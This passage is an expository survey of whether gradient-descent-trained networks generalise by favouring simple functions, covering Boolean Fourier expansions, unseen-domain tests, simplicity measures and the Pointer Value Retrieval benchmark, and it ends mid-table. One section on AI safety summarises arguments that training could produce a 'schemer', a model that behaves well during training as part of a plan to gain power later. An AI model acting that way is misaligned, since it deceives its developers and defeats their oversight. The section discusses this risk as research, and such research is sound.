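# Do networks trained by gradient descent generalise to unseen cases by choosing simple functions? The benchmarks and what they show

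## Networks, training data and Boolean functions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples, called the training data. Many functions match any given set of examples but disagree on other inputs. Machine-learning researchers have long suspected that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), tends to find the simpler of these functions, and that this explains why networks so often give right answers on inputs absent from their training data. Since 2021 several groups have tested this idea by keeping a whole region of possible inputs out of training and then examining what the network does there. Most of these tests use inputs of a few bits, and the algebra behind them is elementary.

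### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The usual building block of a network is the fully connected layer. It takes a list of numbers x and computes s(Wx + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of added constants (also called biases) and s is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. A popular activation, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each layer's output is the next layer's input.

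Training begins with random weights and a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, for instance by the average squared difference. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the slope of the loss as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope and then repeats:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

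where η is the step size, or learning rate. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step is expensive, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch of examples, often a few dozen. The idea goes back to the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, and Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe it as the core strategy of the field. Many experiments use Adam, a variant that scales the step separately for each weight. Nothing in the update rule mentions simplicity. It refers only to error on the training examples.

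A large network can usually bring that error to zero. In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), an update of a 2017 paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, a small network even in 2017. They also showed that SGD finds such fits in practice. They replaced every training label with a random one, which left no pattern to learn, and trained standard networks with the settings unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the networks reached zero training error, while their error on new photographs was about 90 percent, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, one network fitted 95.2 percent of the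 random labels. The same kinds of network classify new photographs well when trained on the true labels, so their ability to fit the data cannot be what makes them generalise.

An interpolator is any function that gives the right label on every training input, whatever it does on other inputs. A useless one is easy to write down. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a "rote" function that stores the training examples and returns an arbitrary label for everything else. SGD has to end at one of the interpolators, and which one depends on more than the data.

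A model with two weights and no activation shows how. Its output is w1x1 + w2x2, and it has a single training example, with input (1, 1) and label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, for instance (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) or (5, −3), but on the new input (1, −1) these four give 2, −2, 0 and 8. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), because the gradient is always a multiple of the training input, so both weights move by the same amount at every step. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument for linear models of any size. When SGD starts from zero, it can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs, and exactly one such combination fits the data perfectly. It is the perfect fit with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights). Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that if training starts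 elsewhere, it ends at the perfect fit nearest to the start, so in the example a model that starts at (2, 0) stays there.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method and network to end at some interpolators rather than others without an explicit rule favouring them. This tendency is harder to describe for networks with activations. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, proved that a shallow ReLU network ends close to the smallest-norm fit when the data are random and have enough dimensions, whereas earlier work had found that no such rule holds in the worst case. The outcome therefore depends on the data, among other things. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a learning system into its architecture (the design of the network), data, task and learning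 rule, which includes the starting weights. Any of these could steer training towards one interpolator, so researchers dispute how much of the effect is due to SGD.

A function can be simple in several ways, for example by having a small norm, being smooth or having a short description. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that how simple a single function is depends on the language chosen to describe it.

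### New inputs from the same source, and from a different one

Most theory of generalisation assumes that the training examples and the new inputs come independently from the same probability distribution. A tester sets some examples aside, trains the network on the rest and measures its error on those set aside. The assumption makes a low error easier to achieve, because types of input that hardly ever occur in training hardly ever occur in the test either, and wrong answers on them add almost nothing to the error.

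Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, drop the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. In one of their examples, a network learns a voting rule from a polarised electorate, in which certain combinations of votes never occur, and then has to apply the rule to an electorate that is not polarised. In the extreme case, the test inputs come from an unseen domain, which is a region of possible inputs, defined by a rule, that contributes no training examples. If two functions fit the training data perfectly and differ only inside the unseen domain, more data from the training distribution cannot distinguish them, and only the network's implicit bias determines which one it learns. Abbe and colleagues concede that inside such a region "all bets are off". They aimed to find out what the network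 computes there, whether or not it is right.

### Why bits

Networks trained on photographs are hard to test completely, because nobody can list all possible photographs or say exactly which of them a training set covers. Testing a network on a sample of new photographs reveals only part of the function it has learned. Researchers therefore use Boolean inputs, in which every entry is one of two values. There are 2^d possible inputs with d bits, so three bits give 8 inputs and fifteen give 32,768. Abbe and colleagues used fifteen bits for their main experiments in 2024 because a computer can still generate the complete training set at that size. The tester can withhold an exact region, such as every input whose first two bits are both −1, and train the network on everything else. Afterwards, the tester can run the network on all 32,768 inputs and record the entire function it has learned.

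Boolean inputs differ from ordinary data such as pictures and sentences, which are not arbitrary strings of bits. Most strings of letters, for example, are not sentences. Abbe and colleagues argue that arithmetic and logic are closer to the Boolean case, because almost any combination of symbols is a legitimate input in those subjects and no training set can cover them all.

Each bit is +1 or −1 instead of the usual 0 or 1. This makes the algebra easier because the square of either value is 1, so a polynomial in these bits never needs a squared or cubed variable, only products of different bits.

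### The Fourier-Walsh expansion

Every function that assigns a number to each string of d bits is a sum of products of bits, each multiplied by a coefficient, and there is only one such sum for each function. This sum is the function's Fourier-Walsh expansion. For three bits the available products are 1 (the product of no bits), x1, x2, x3, x1x2, x1x3, x2x3 and x1x2x3. In general, with T standing for any set of bit positions,

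f(x) = sum over all T of c(T) × (the product of the bits in T)

*Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lecture notes by O'Donnell and Tan (2012), gives a short proof that each function on d bits can be written as exactly one linear combination of products of the input bits. Such a function is a table of 2^d values. There are also 2^d products, and their linear combinations can produce every table, so no two different combinations produce the same table.

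Their first example is the majority vote of three bits, which is +1 if at least two of the bits are +1 and −1 otherwise:

Maj(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2

At (1, 1, −1), the three single bits add up to 1 and their product is −1, so the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is correct. At (−1, −1, −1), the sum is −3 and the product is −1, so the formula gives (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, which is also correct. Without the triple product, the formula would give 1/2 and −3/2, which have the right signs. Including the product corrects the value to exactly 1 or −1.

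The coefficient of a product is the function times that product, averaged over every possible input. The table shows this calculation for x1 and x1x2x3.

| x1, x2, x3 | Majority | Majority × x1 | Majority × x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
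| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The averages 1/2 and −1/2 are the coefficients in the formula, and the 0 under "Majority" is the coefficient of the constant 1. The method works because two different products, multiplied together, give +1 on exactly half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so every term of the expansion cancels in the average except the one whose coefficient is being computed. The method requires only the output of f on each input, not a formula, so f can be a trained network. Abbe and colleagues used it this way to find out what their networks had learned.

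The coefficients also measure error, because the average squared difference between two functions over all inputs equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Comparing the trained network's coefficients with those of the target function (the rule that produced the labels) therefore shows how large the network's error is and which terms it comes from.

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term of its expansion. Three-bit majority has degree 3, the function x1 + x2 has degree 1 and a constant has degree 0. This definition is standard, and *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses it with the same expansion. Degree does not always match how simple a function is to describe. The product of all fifteen bits, known as their parity, is a single term but has the highest degree possible on fifteen bits.

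A sparse function depends on only a few of the input bits. If the input has fifteen bits, the majority of x1, x2 and x3 is sparse because the other twelve bits do not affect it. A function of three bits has degree at most 3, but a function of low degree is not necessarily sparse. For example, the sum of all fifteen bits has degree 1 and depends on every bit.

Degree can tell interpolators apart, as a two-bit case from Abbe and colleagues shows. Let the target function be x1x2, and leave the input (−1, −1) out of training. The expression (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is zero on the other three inputs, so

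x1x2 + c(1 − x1)(1 − x2)

fits the training data perfectly for every number c. With c = 0 this is the target itself, of degree 2. With c = −1 the product x1x2 cancels and x1 + x2 − 1 remains, of degree 1. Every other value of c gives degree 2. On the withheld input the target is 1 and the degree-1 function is −3, so a tester who computes the coefficients after training will have no trouble seeing which of them the network is closer to. For harder cases, where several interpolators share the same degree, Abbe and colleagues use a finer comparison based on the squared coefficients at each degree.

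### The models

Five kinds of model recur in the experiments and theorems.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of fully connected layers. It receives the bits directly as a list of numbers. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) trained an MLP with four hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and the output.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, first turns each bit into a list of numbers (256 in the 2022 experiments). Its layers then combine information from different positions through attention, a mechanism in which the weight one position gives another depends on the contents of both.

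An MLP-Mixer begins with the same kind of lists but has no attention. It alternates between small MLPs that combine values across positions and small MLPs that work on each position separately.

A random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. Training it amounts to linear regression on a large set of random functions of the input, which makes theorems much easier to prove. The model also approximates some real networks. Simon and colleagues describe how very wide networks, with one common scaling of the starting weights, train in a "lazy" way: the hidden layers barely change, and many tiny adjustments add up to change the output. A different scaling produces "rich" training, in which the hidden layers adapt to the task. Mean-field networks, which scale the output down so that the weights have to move further, train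 in the rich way.

A linear network has several layers but no activation function, so it can compute only weighted sums of the input bits plus a constant, and its degree never exceeds 1. It still trains differently from ordinary linear regression, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. When its weights start small, it learns the strongest components of its task before the weaker ones.

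## Why a score on unseen cases is hard to interpret

A test of generalisation usually produces one number, such as the share of right answers on inputs absent from training. Researchers would like to use this number to infer whether the network prefers simple functions, but it also depends on the rule the tester chose, which inputs were withheld and how much training data there was. The inference also depends on what counts as simple.

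### One network, two scores

The two-bit case, with (−1, −1) missing from training, shows how much the score depends on the tester's rule.

| x1, x2 | x1x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 (withheld) | 1 | −3 |

Suppose two testers each train a network on the three inputs other than (−1, −1), the first with x1x2 as the target function and the second with x1 + x2 − 1. Their training data are identical, so if they also use the same starting weights and batches, they get identical networks. If the networks output −3 on (−1, −1), the first tester records a squared error of 16 and the second records zero, and if they output 1, these errors are reversed.

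A low score shows that the network's bias does not match the tester's rule, and a high score shows that it does. Neither score shows whether that bias is towards simple functions. A network with a strong bias towards low-degree functions fails on the product because of that bias. Abbe and colleagues see no reason to expect training to settle on the target when other functions fit the data equally well, and there are usually a great many such functions. With fifteen bits, withholding every input that has x1 = x2 = −1 removes 8,192 inputs. Even if the outputs can only be +1 or −1, the number of functions that fit the remaining data has 2,467 digits.

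Marking answers as right or wrong loses further information. A tester who checks only the sign cannot tell an output of −3 from an output of −1, even though the two outputs on the withheld input come from different functions. The function that outputs −1 there is +1 only when both bits are +1, and its expansion, (x1 + x2 + x1x2 − 1)/2, has degree 2 rather than 1. The coefficients of the learned function avoid both problems because they preserve the exact outputs and do not depend on the tester's rule.

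### Copying from neighbours

Testers most often choose the withheld inputs at random. When the inputs are strings of bits, a program that has learned no rule can do very well on such a test. For example, it can store the training examples and give each new input the most common label among the stored inputs that differ from it in exactly one bit. Every fifteen-bit input has fifteen neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and if the tester withholds a random tenth of all inputs, about thirteen or fourteen of those neighbours are in the training set.

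If the target is the majority of x1, x2 and x3, at most two of the fifteen possible single-bit flips change the label, so the vote among neighbouring inputs is right on practically every test input. If the target is the parity of all fifteen bits, every flip changes the label and the vote is always wrong. This program can therefore get almost any score on a random split, depending on how often neighbouring inputs share a label.

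Withholding a whole region from training makes it harder to copy the right label from neighbouring inputs. If the tester removes every input with x1 = x2 = −1, each test input in that region loses thirteen of its fifteen neighbours. The two that remain have (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) in the first two positions. For the target x1x2, both are labelled −1 while the right answer is +1, so a vote between them is wrong throughout the region. For the three-bit majority, the vote is right half the time.

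Abbe and colleagues withhold regions for this reason, and say their test rules out memorisation. It does rule out recalling stored answers, but the program can still copy labels from across the boundary. If the target is x3, both remaining neighbours have the right label and the program gets a perfect score. A region is a useful test only if the target depends on the bits that define the region.

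### Points, regions and functions

"Unseen" can mean that individual inputs, chosen at random, are missing from the training set. Suppose each input has fifteen bits and the target depends only on x1 and x2. Each of the four combinations of x1 and x2 occurs in 8,192 inputs, and about 7,370 of these remain for training after the tester removes a random tenth of all inputs. A network that learns which two bits matter can therefore predict the missing outputs, so this kind of test measures whether the network can ignore the other thirteen bits.

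"Unseen" can also mean that a region is missing, so that one of the four combinations never occurs in training. Knowing which bits matter is then not enough to determine the answer. Abbe and colleagues define their unseen domains for sparse functions because the distinction between a missing point and a missing region is clear there. If a function depends on all fifteen bits, every input is its own combination, and it is hard to say whether a missing input is a missing point or a very small missing region.

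Some researchers instead train a network on many functions and test it on one they didn't use to label any training examples, though the network may have seen every input before. A network can do well on one kind of test and badly on another, so a claim that it "generalises to unseen cases" means little unless the researchers specify what they left out of training.

### Measures that disagree

A tester who knows exactly which function the network has learned still has to decide whether that function is simple. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that researchers use several inequivalent notions of simplicity, including degree.

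Sensitivity is another measure of complexity. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) defines the sensitivity of a Boolean function at an input as the number of single bits that would change the output if flipped. Averaging over all inputs gives one number for the whole function. Parity has the highest possible value, because flipping any bit of any input changes the output.

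For images, researchers often measure simplicity by frequency. Low-frequency components of an image are gradual changes in brightness or colour, and high-frequency components are fine detail. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures how strongly a classifier reacts to changes in each frequency band and treats the low-frequency share of the total as the classifier's simplicity bias. Using a share avoids confusing a network that can compute only crude functions with one that tends to learn them even though it can compute more complex ones. For functions of bits, the closest equivalent to frequency is degree, since a product of many bits changes sign when any one of them is flipped.

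A function can also count as simple if it has a short description. One practical way to measure this is to write all the function's outputs in a fixed order and compress the resulting string. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) uses the Lempel-Ziv method, which describes a string as a series of copies of earlier pieces and is related to the method used in ZIP files.

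The table gives three of these measures for functions of fifteen bits. The last row is for a function whose 32,768 outputs come from coin flips.

| Function | Degree | Average sensitivity | Compressed list of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | a few copies |
| Majority of x1, x2, x3 | 3 | 1.5 | a few copies |
| +1 only if all bits are +1 | 15 | 0.0009 | a few copies |
| Parity of all bits | 15 | 15 | about 30 copies |
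| Coin flips | almost always 15 | about 7.5 | no useful compression |

The function x1 is much simpler by degree than the function that checks whether all bits are +1, but more complex by average sensitivity, because the checking function is −1 almost everywhere and flipping a bit rarely changes its output. Parity is more complex than the coin flips by sensitivity but far simpler by compression. Each time its list of outputs doubles in length, the new half consists of two pieces that have already occurred, so a compressor needs only two more copies. A program for parity is also short.

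Networks trained by gradient descent have difficulty learning parity, even though a short program can compute it. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a noisy form of gradient descent teaches ReLU networks with one hidden layer nothing meaningful about any fixed parity of more than a certain number of bits. Earlier theorems had shown only that every such method fails on some parity, so an obvious one, such as the parity of all the bits, might still have been easy. The difficulty also depends on the data and the training method. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites proofs that gradient-trained networks can learn parities when some inputs are more common than others, and that a variant of SGD which uses only the signs of the gradient can learn parities of a few bits. Parity is a simple function that these networks do not readily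 learn if "simple" means having a short program, but their difficulty is what a preference for simplicity would predict if it means low degree or low sensitivity.

### The shortest program

The most general measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It has two well-known defects.

Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed. Suppose a program could calculate it for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so no program can calculate the complexity of every string. Searching directly for the shortest program also fails, because some candidates run forever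 and no general method identifies them. A short program that is still running might yet print the string.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. But that constant can be large. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that for one particular string the gap between two languages can be "literally anything". For example, a language could have a one-letter command that prints the coin-flip table above, which would make the table simpler than parity in that language. Most people would call this cheating, but ruling it out requires an argument about which languages to allow.

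Sterkenburg applies the point to neural networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), sampled networks with random weights and found that functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity turned up far more often than others. They treated this complexity as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and likened the result to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses with shorter programs. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but not that it shows a preference for objective simplicity. Every method of prediction corresponds to some way of compressing data, and so prefers what is simple under that compression. A match between networks and Lempel-Ziv, one popular compressor, is evidence of one particular preference, and researchers still have to find out which kinds of data it helps with.

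Mingard and colleagues offer a partial reply, reporting that other measures of complexity gave similar results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, also has the impression that different measures often agree. He does not assume "simplicity realism", his name for the view that they all track one objective property. Parity is a reason for caution, because the measures disagree about it completely. Sterkenburg's objection does little to undermine experiments on bits, because a tester can define "simple" in advance as low degree and then check whether networks prefer functions of low degree, which requires no universal notion of simplicity.

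### Two attempts at a usable measure

Two groups proposed measures in 2026 that work on trained networks of ordinary size. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, start from the cost of sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first send a rule and then correct its mistakes, so the total is

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per example to correct it)

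where N is the number of training examples. A crude rule is cheap to describe but costs more per example. Suppose it takes 100 bits plus half a bit per example, while an accurate rule takes 1,000 bits plus a tenth of a bit per example. The crude rule is cheaper up to 2,250 examples and the accurate one beyond that. If networks behave like the cheapest code, they should switch from one rule to the other as the data set grows.

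Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image had three clues: the shape of the digit, its colour and a small watermark in the last column of pixels. Colour was easy to use but unreliable. The watermarks were highly informative, but they came from a bank of arbitrary patterns that the network had to memorise. To estimate the description length of a clue, they scrambled the other two, trained networks on more and more examples, and added up how much worse each network predicted the next batch than the final network did. They then trained new networks on images with all three clues intact. To find out which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

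With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the shape of the digit. In a second set of experiments, more data made them switch from shape to watermarks, which made them less reliable on images from new sources. The first switch took less data when the colour was noisier, and the second took more data when the bank of watermarks was larger. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump, and the theory covers only rules that use entirely separate clues.

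These results make a single test score harder to interpret, because the same kind of network can learn different rules from data sets of different sizes. When two rules both fit the training data perfectly, neither needs corrections, so the formula favours the rule with the shorter description, however many examples are added. In the two-bit case, if the sum had a shorter description than the product, adding more copies of the same three inputs would never favour the product.

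The measure is partly circular as evidence that networks prefer simple functions, because it defines a "simple" rule as one that this kind of network learns from few examples. Carlsmith warns about a similar habit of defining simpler hypotheses as the ones that were more probable to begin with, which he calls "trivial simplicity". The experiment is still informative, because Marty and colleagues measured each clue separately and then predicted what would happen when the clues competed. But it does not connect the networks' choices to any measure of simplicity that is independent of networks.

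Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, extend the idea of degree to networks that process photographs and text. A full polynomial in thousands of variables would have far too many terms, so they look at the network along straight lines. They take two images, blend one gradually into the other, record the network's output along the way and fit a polynomial in one variable to it. The effective degree is

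|c1| × 1 + |c2| × 2 + |c3| × 3 + …

where ck is the coefficient of the fitted component of degree k. They average it over many pairs of images. An output that changes in a straight line contributes only through c1, while one that swings back and forth needs components of higher degree.

In the two-bit case, the formula x1 + x2 − 1 stays at −1 along the whole line between the training inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The product starts at −1, rises to 0 at the midpoint and returns to −1, so along this line it is a polynomial of degree 2. The two functions agree at both ends, but the measure separates them by their values in between, without using the withheld input.

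Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings. The effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy). It did better than sharpness, a common alternative that measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The researchers also added the effective degree to the training loss as a penalty. This raised the test accuracy of a small transformer on CIFAR-10 from 87.8 to 90.8 percent, and gave smaller gains on ImageNet and on several language and game-playing tasks. The penalty experiments are better evidence than the correlation, because in them the researchers changed the effective degree and observed the result. Some of the correlation may come from selection, because they tried other ways of weighting the coefficients and kept the one that worked best.

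They also report that the penalty can do harm when a simple feature is easy to exploit but unreliable, as colour was in the digit experiments.

A low effective degree goes with good generalisation on these tasks, but that does not establish that SGD prefers functions of low effective degree. In one experiment, a network learned division modulo 97 from 30 percent of the possible cases. It first memorised the training examples and only much later began to answer new cases correctly, a delay known as grokking. The effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the error on new cases fell, and then declined. If training had stopped early, the network would have fitted its training data with a comparatively complex function.

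### Training method or design

A measured preference for simple functions may come from SGD or from the architecture. If a linear network learns a function of degree 1, that is not evidence about SGD, because the network cannot represent a function of higher degree. Other architectures can represent every function on the input bits but may still make some of them much easier to reach. Mingard and colleagues, among others, sampled networks with random weights to try to measure this effect without training.

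The starting weights also affect the score. Das and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with SGD at a low learning rate, changing only the scale of the random starting weights. Every version fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training images, but accuracy on test images fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed this gap. Using Adam instead of SGD shrank it to 4.3 points. The gap disappeared, and accuracy reached 94.2 percent, when they used SGD with a much higher learning rate, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), a penalty on large weights and randomly altered copies of the images.

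Das and colleagues conclude that how much a network retains of its starting point depends on the whole training procedure. They measured accuracy, not simplicity, so their experiment does not show which networks learned simpler functions. But "SGD" is too vague as an explanation of generalisation, because two runs of SGD on the same architecture and data can fit the training set almost perfectly and still differ by more than 26 points in accuracy on new images.

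### Why the answer matters for AI safety

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that this ambiguity limits what safety testing can establish. Two networks can perform equally well in training, yet compute their answers differently and behave differently in new situations. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour mostly by choosing its training data, so they do not fully determine which function it learns. The paper concludes that standard testing cannot provide enough assurance for widely used general-purpose systems, and that researchers need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure.

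A preference for simplicity could make matters worse. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule of thumb that works on most training examples may be simpler than the behaviour the developers intended. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues illustrate this with a result from Bayesian statistics, where each solution has an approximate cost of

n × loss + λ × log n

with n the number of examples and λ a measure of the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable one. If the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.1 per example but a λ higher by 100, the simple and wrong solution stays ahead until there are about 9,100 examples. The theorem is about Bayesian inference, not SGD. As evidence that SGD can behave similarly, they cite work by Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers on regression problems and found that the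 networks first approached a simple general solution and then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems. That is one toy task, and it leaves open how far the formula applies to large models.

The paper also considers the view that practical methods have worked without a theory so far and may continue to. It responds by comparing them to steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison makes it reasonable to worry about relying on methods without a theory, but it is not evidence about networks.

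Carlsmith considers whether SGD selects for simplicity as part of a more specific concern, that training might produce a schemer, which is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate such a plan. If training favours models with simple goals, there are many possible schemers whose goals might be simple enough, whereas a model that does what its developers want must have a goal close to the one they specified. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has made an argument of this kind, defining simplicity as the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the weights that the network uses for the algorithm, because an algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more for other tasks.

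Carlsmith thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be tiny. A capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so the only extra complexity comes from picking one of them as its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion. Very strong selection for simplicity could also have odd results. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins might pursue that instead. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because it leaves out the path that training takes from one set of weights to the next.

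## Pointer Value Retrieval: withholding combinations of digits

In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark to test whether networks learn rules or just copy the labels of similar training examples. One part of each input, the pointer, determines which other part the label depends on. They chose this kind of task because it requires indirection, the ability to follow an instruction about where to look next, which neuroscientists consider a key component of human reasoning.

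### The task

In the basic version the input is a string of eleven digits, and the first digit is the pointer. A pointer of 0 selects the second digit in the string, a pointer of 1 selects the third, and so on up to 9, which selects the last. For example, in

3 7 0 4 6 9 1 5 2 8 8

the pointer is 3, so it selects the fifth digit and the label is 6. The remaining nine digits have no effect. Changing the pointer to 4 changes the label to 9, even though the other ten digits are the same as before.

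An image version arranges four handwritten digits in a 2 × 2 square, with the pointer at the top left. The network receives only the pixels, so it has to learn to read the digits as well as to follow the pointer.

Zhang and colleagues make the tasks harder in two ways. First, they replace the selected digit with a window of consecutive digits and use the sum of those digits modulo 10 as the label. With one extra digit, the string above gives 6 + 9 = 15 and a label of 5; with two, it gives 6 + 9 + 1 = 16 and a label of 6. The number of extra digits, m, is the complexity of the task. Second, they withhold certain combinations of digits from training and test the network only on those combinations.

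### Noise sensitivity

Changing any one digit in the window changes the last digit of the sum, so a wider window means more neighbouring strings with misleading labels.

Zhang and colleagues measure this effect with noise sensitivity, a standard quantity for functions of bits. The noise sensitivity of a function f is the probability that its output changes when each bit of a random input string is flipped independently with a small probability δ. To apply this to their task, they write each digit in binary.

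The calculation is easy for parity, which is the equivalent of the sum modulo 10 for bits. Noise multiplies each bit by +1 with probability 1 − δ and by −1 with probability δ, so by 1 − 2δ on average. It multiplies the product of w bits by (1 − 2δ)^w on average, and the probability that the product changes sign is

(1 − (1 − 2δ)^w) / 2

The table gives the noise sensitivity of three window functions for δ = 0.05. The minimum is +1 only if every bit in the window is +1.

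| Bits in the window | Parity | Majority | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Very many | 50% | 14.4% | 0% |

A wider window therefore makes the task more sensitive to noise if the label is a parity, but less sensitive if it is a minimum. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with digits, and noise sensitivity predicted which tasks were hard for networks to learn. Of the functions they tried, only the sum modulo 10 became noticeably harder to learn as the window widened.

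Stacking functions can also raise noise sensitivity, as *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) notes for the three-bit majority. If each input bit has a 5 percent chance of being flipped, the output of a single majority has a 7.1 percent chance of changing. When majorities are stacked three layers deep, with each one above the first layer taking three outputs from the layer below, the chance rises to 13.6 percent.

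Noise sensitivity is closely related to degree, because noise shrinks every term of k bits by the factor (1 − 2δ)^k. The noise stability of a function is the average of f(x) × f(y), which equals

sum over k of (1 − 2δ)^k × (the squared coefficients at degree k, added up)

If the outputs are +1 and −1, noise sensitivity is (1 − noise stability)/2. The squared coefficients of the three-bit majority sum to 3/4 at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3. Its noise stability at δ = 0.05 is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.729 = 0.857, which gives the noise sensitivity of 7.1 percent in the table. A function with very low noise sensitivity must have most of its weight at low degree.

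### Results on matched data

Zhang and colleagues first tested networks on new strings from the same distribution as the training strings. They trained MLPs on about a hundred to a million strings, with m from 0 to 3. The MLPs always fitted the training strings perfectly. On new strings, they did no better than guessing when trained on little data, but their accuracy jumped to 100 percent with enough data.

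A transformer and an MLP-Mixer needed fewer examples than the MLP, although they have almost six times as many weights. An MLP with layers twice as wide did about as well as the original, so size alone does not explain the difference. All these networks trained with SGD and the same settings, so the result is early evidence that the architecture matters. Most of the examples were needed for learning to follow the pointer. When the researchers fixed the pointer at 0, the MLP-Mixer needed several orders of magnitude fewer examples.

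In larger experiments, with up to 50 million strings, the MLP-Mixer reached 100 percent accuracy on new strings after training on about 5 × 10^(m+3) examples. That is 5,000 examples for a single digit and ten times as many for each extra digit. There are 10^(m+2) combinations of pointer and window, so each occurs about 50 times in such a training set. A network that had learned which positions to ignore could therefore memorise the label for every combination without learning to add.

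The formula is at best approximate. In the same paper, some MLP-Mixers generalised well at m = 5 after training on 5 million strings, a hundredth of the number the formula gives. Those strings can cover at most half of the 10 million combinations at m = 5, so these networks had probably learned more than a lookup table.

### Digits missing from a position

For a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues removed certain digits from certain positions in the image version.

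| Pointer | Selected position | Digits missing there in training | Labels that occur in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Top right | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 to 6 | Bottom left | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 7 to 9 | Bottom right | 0, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

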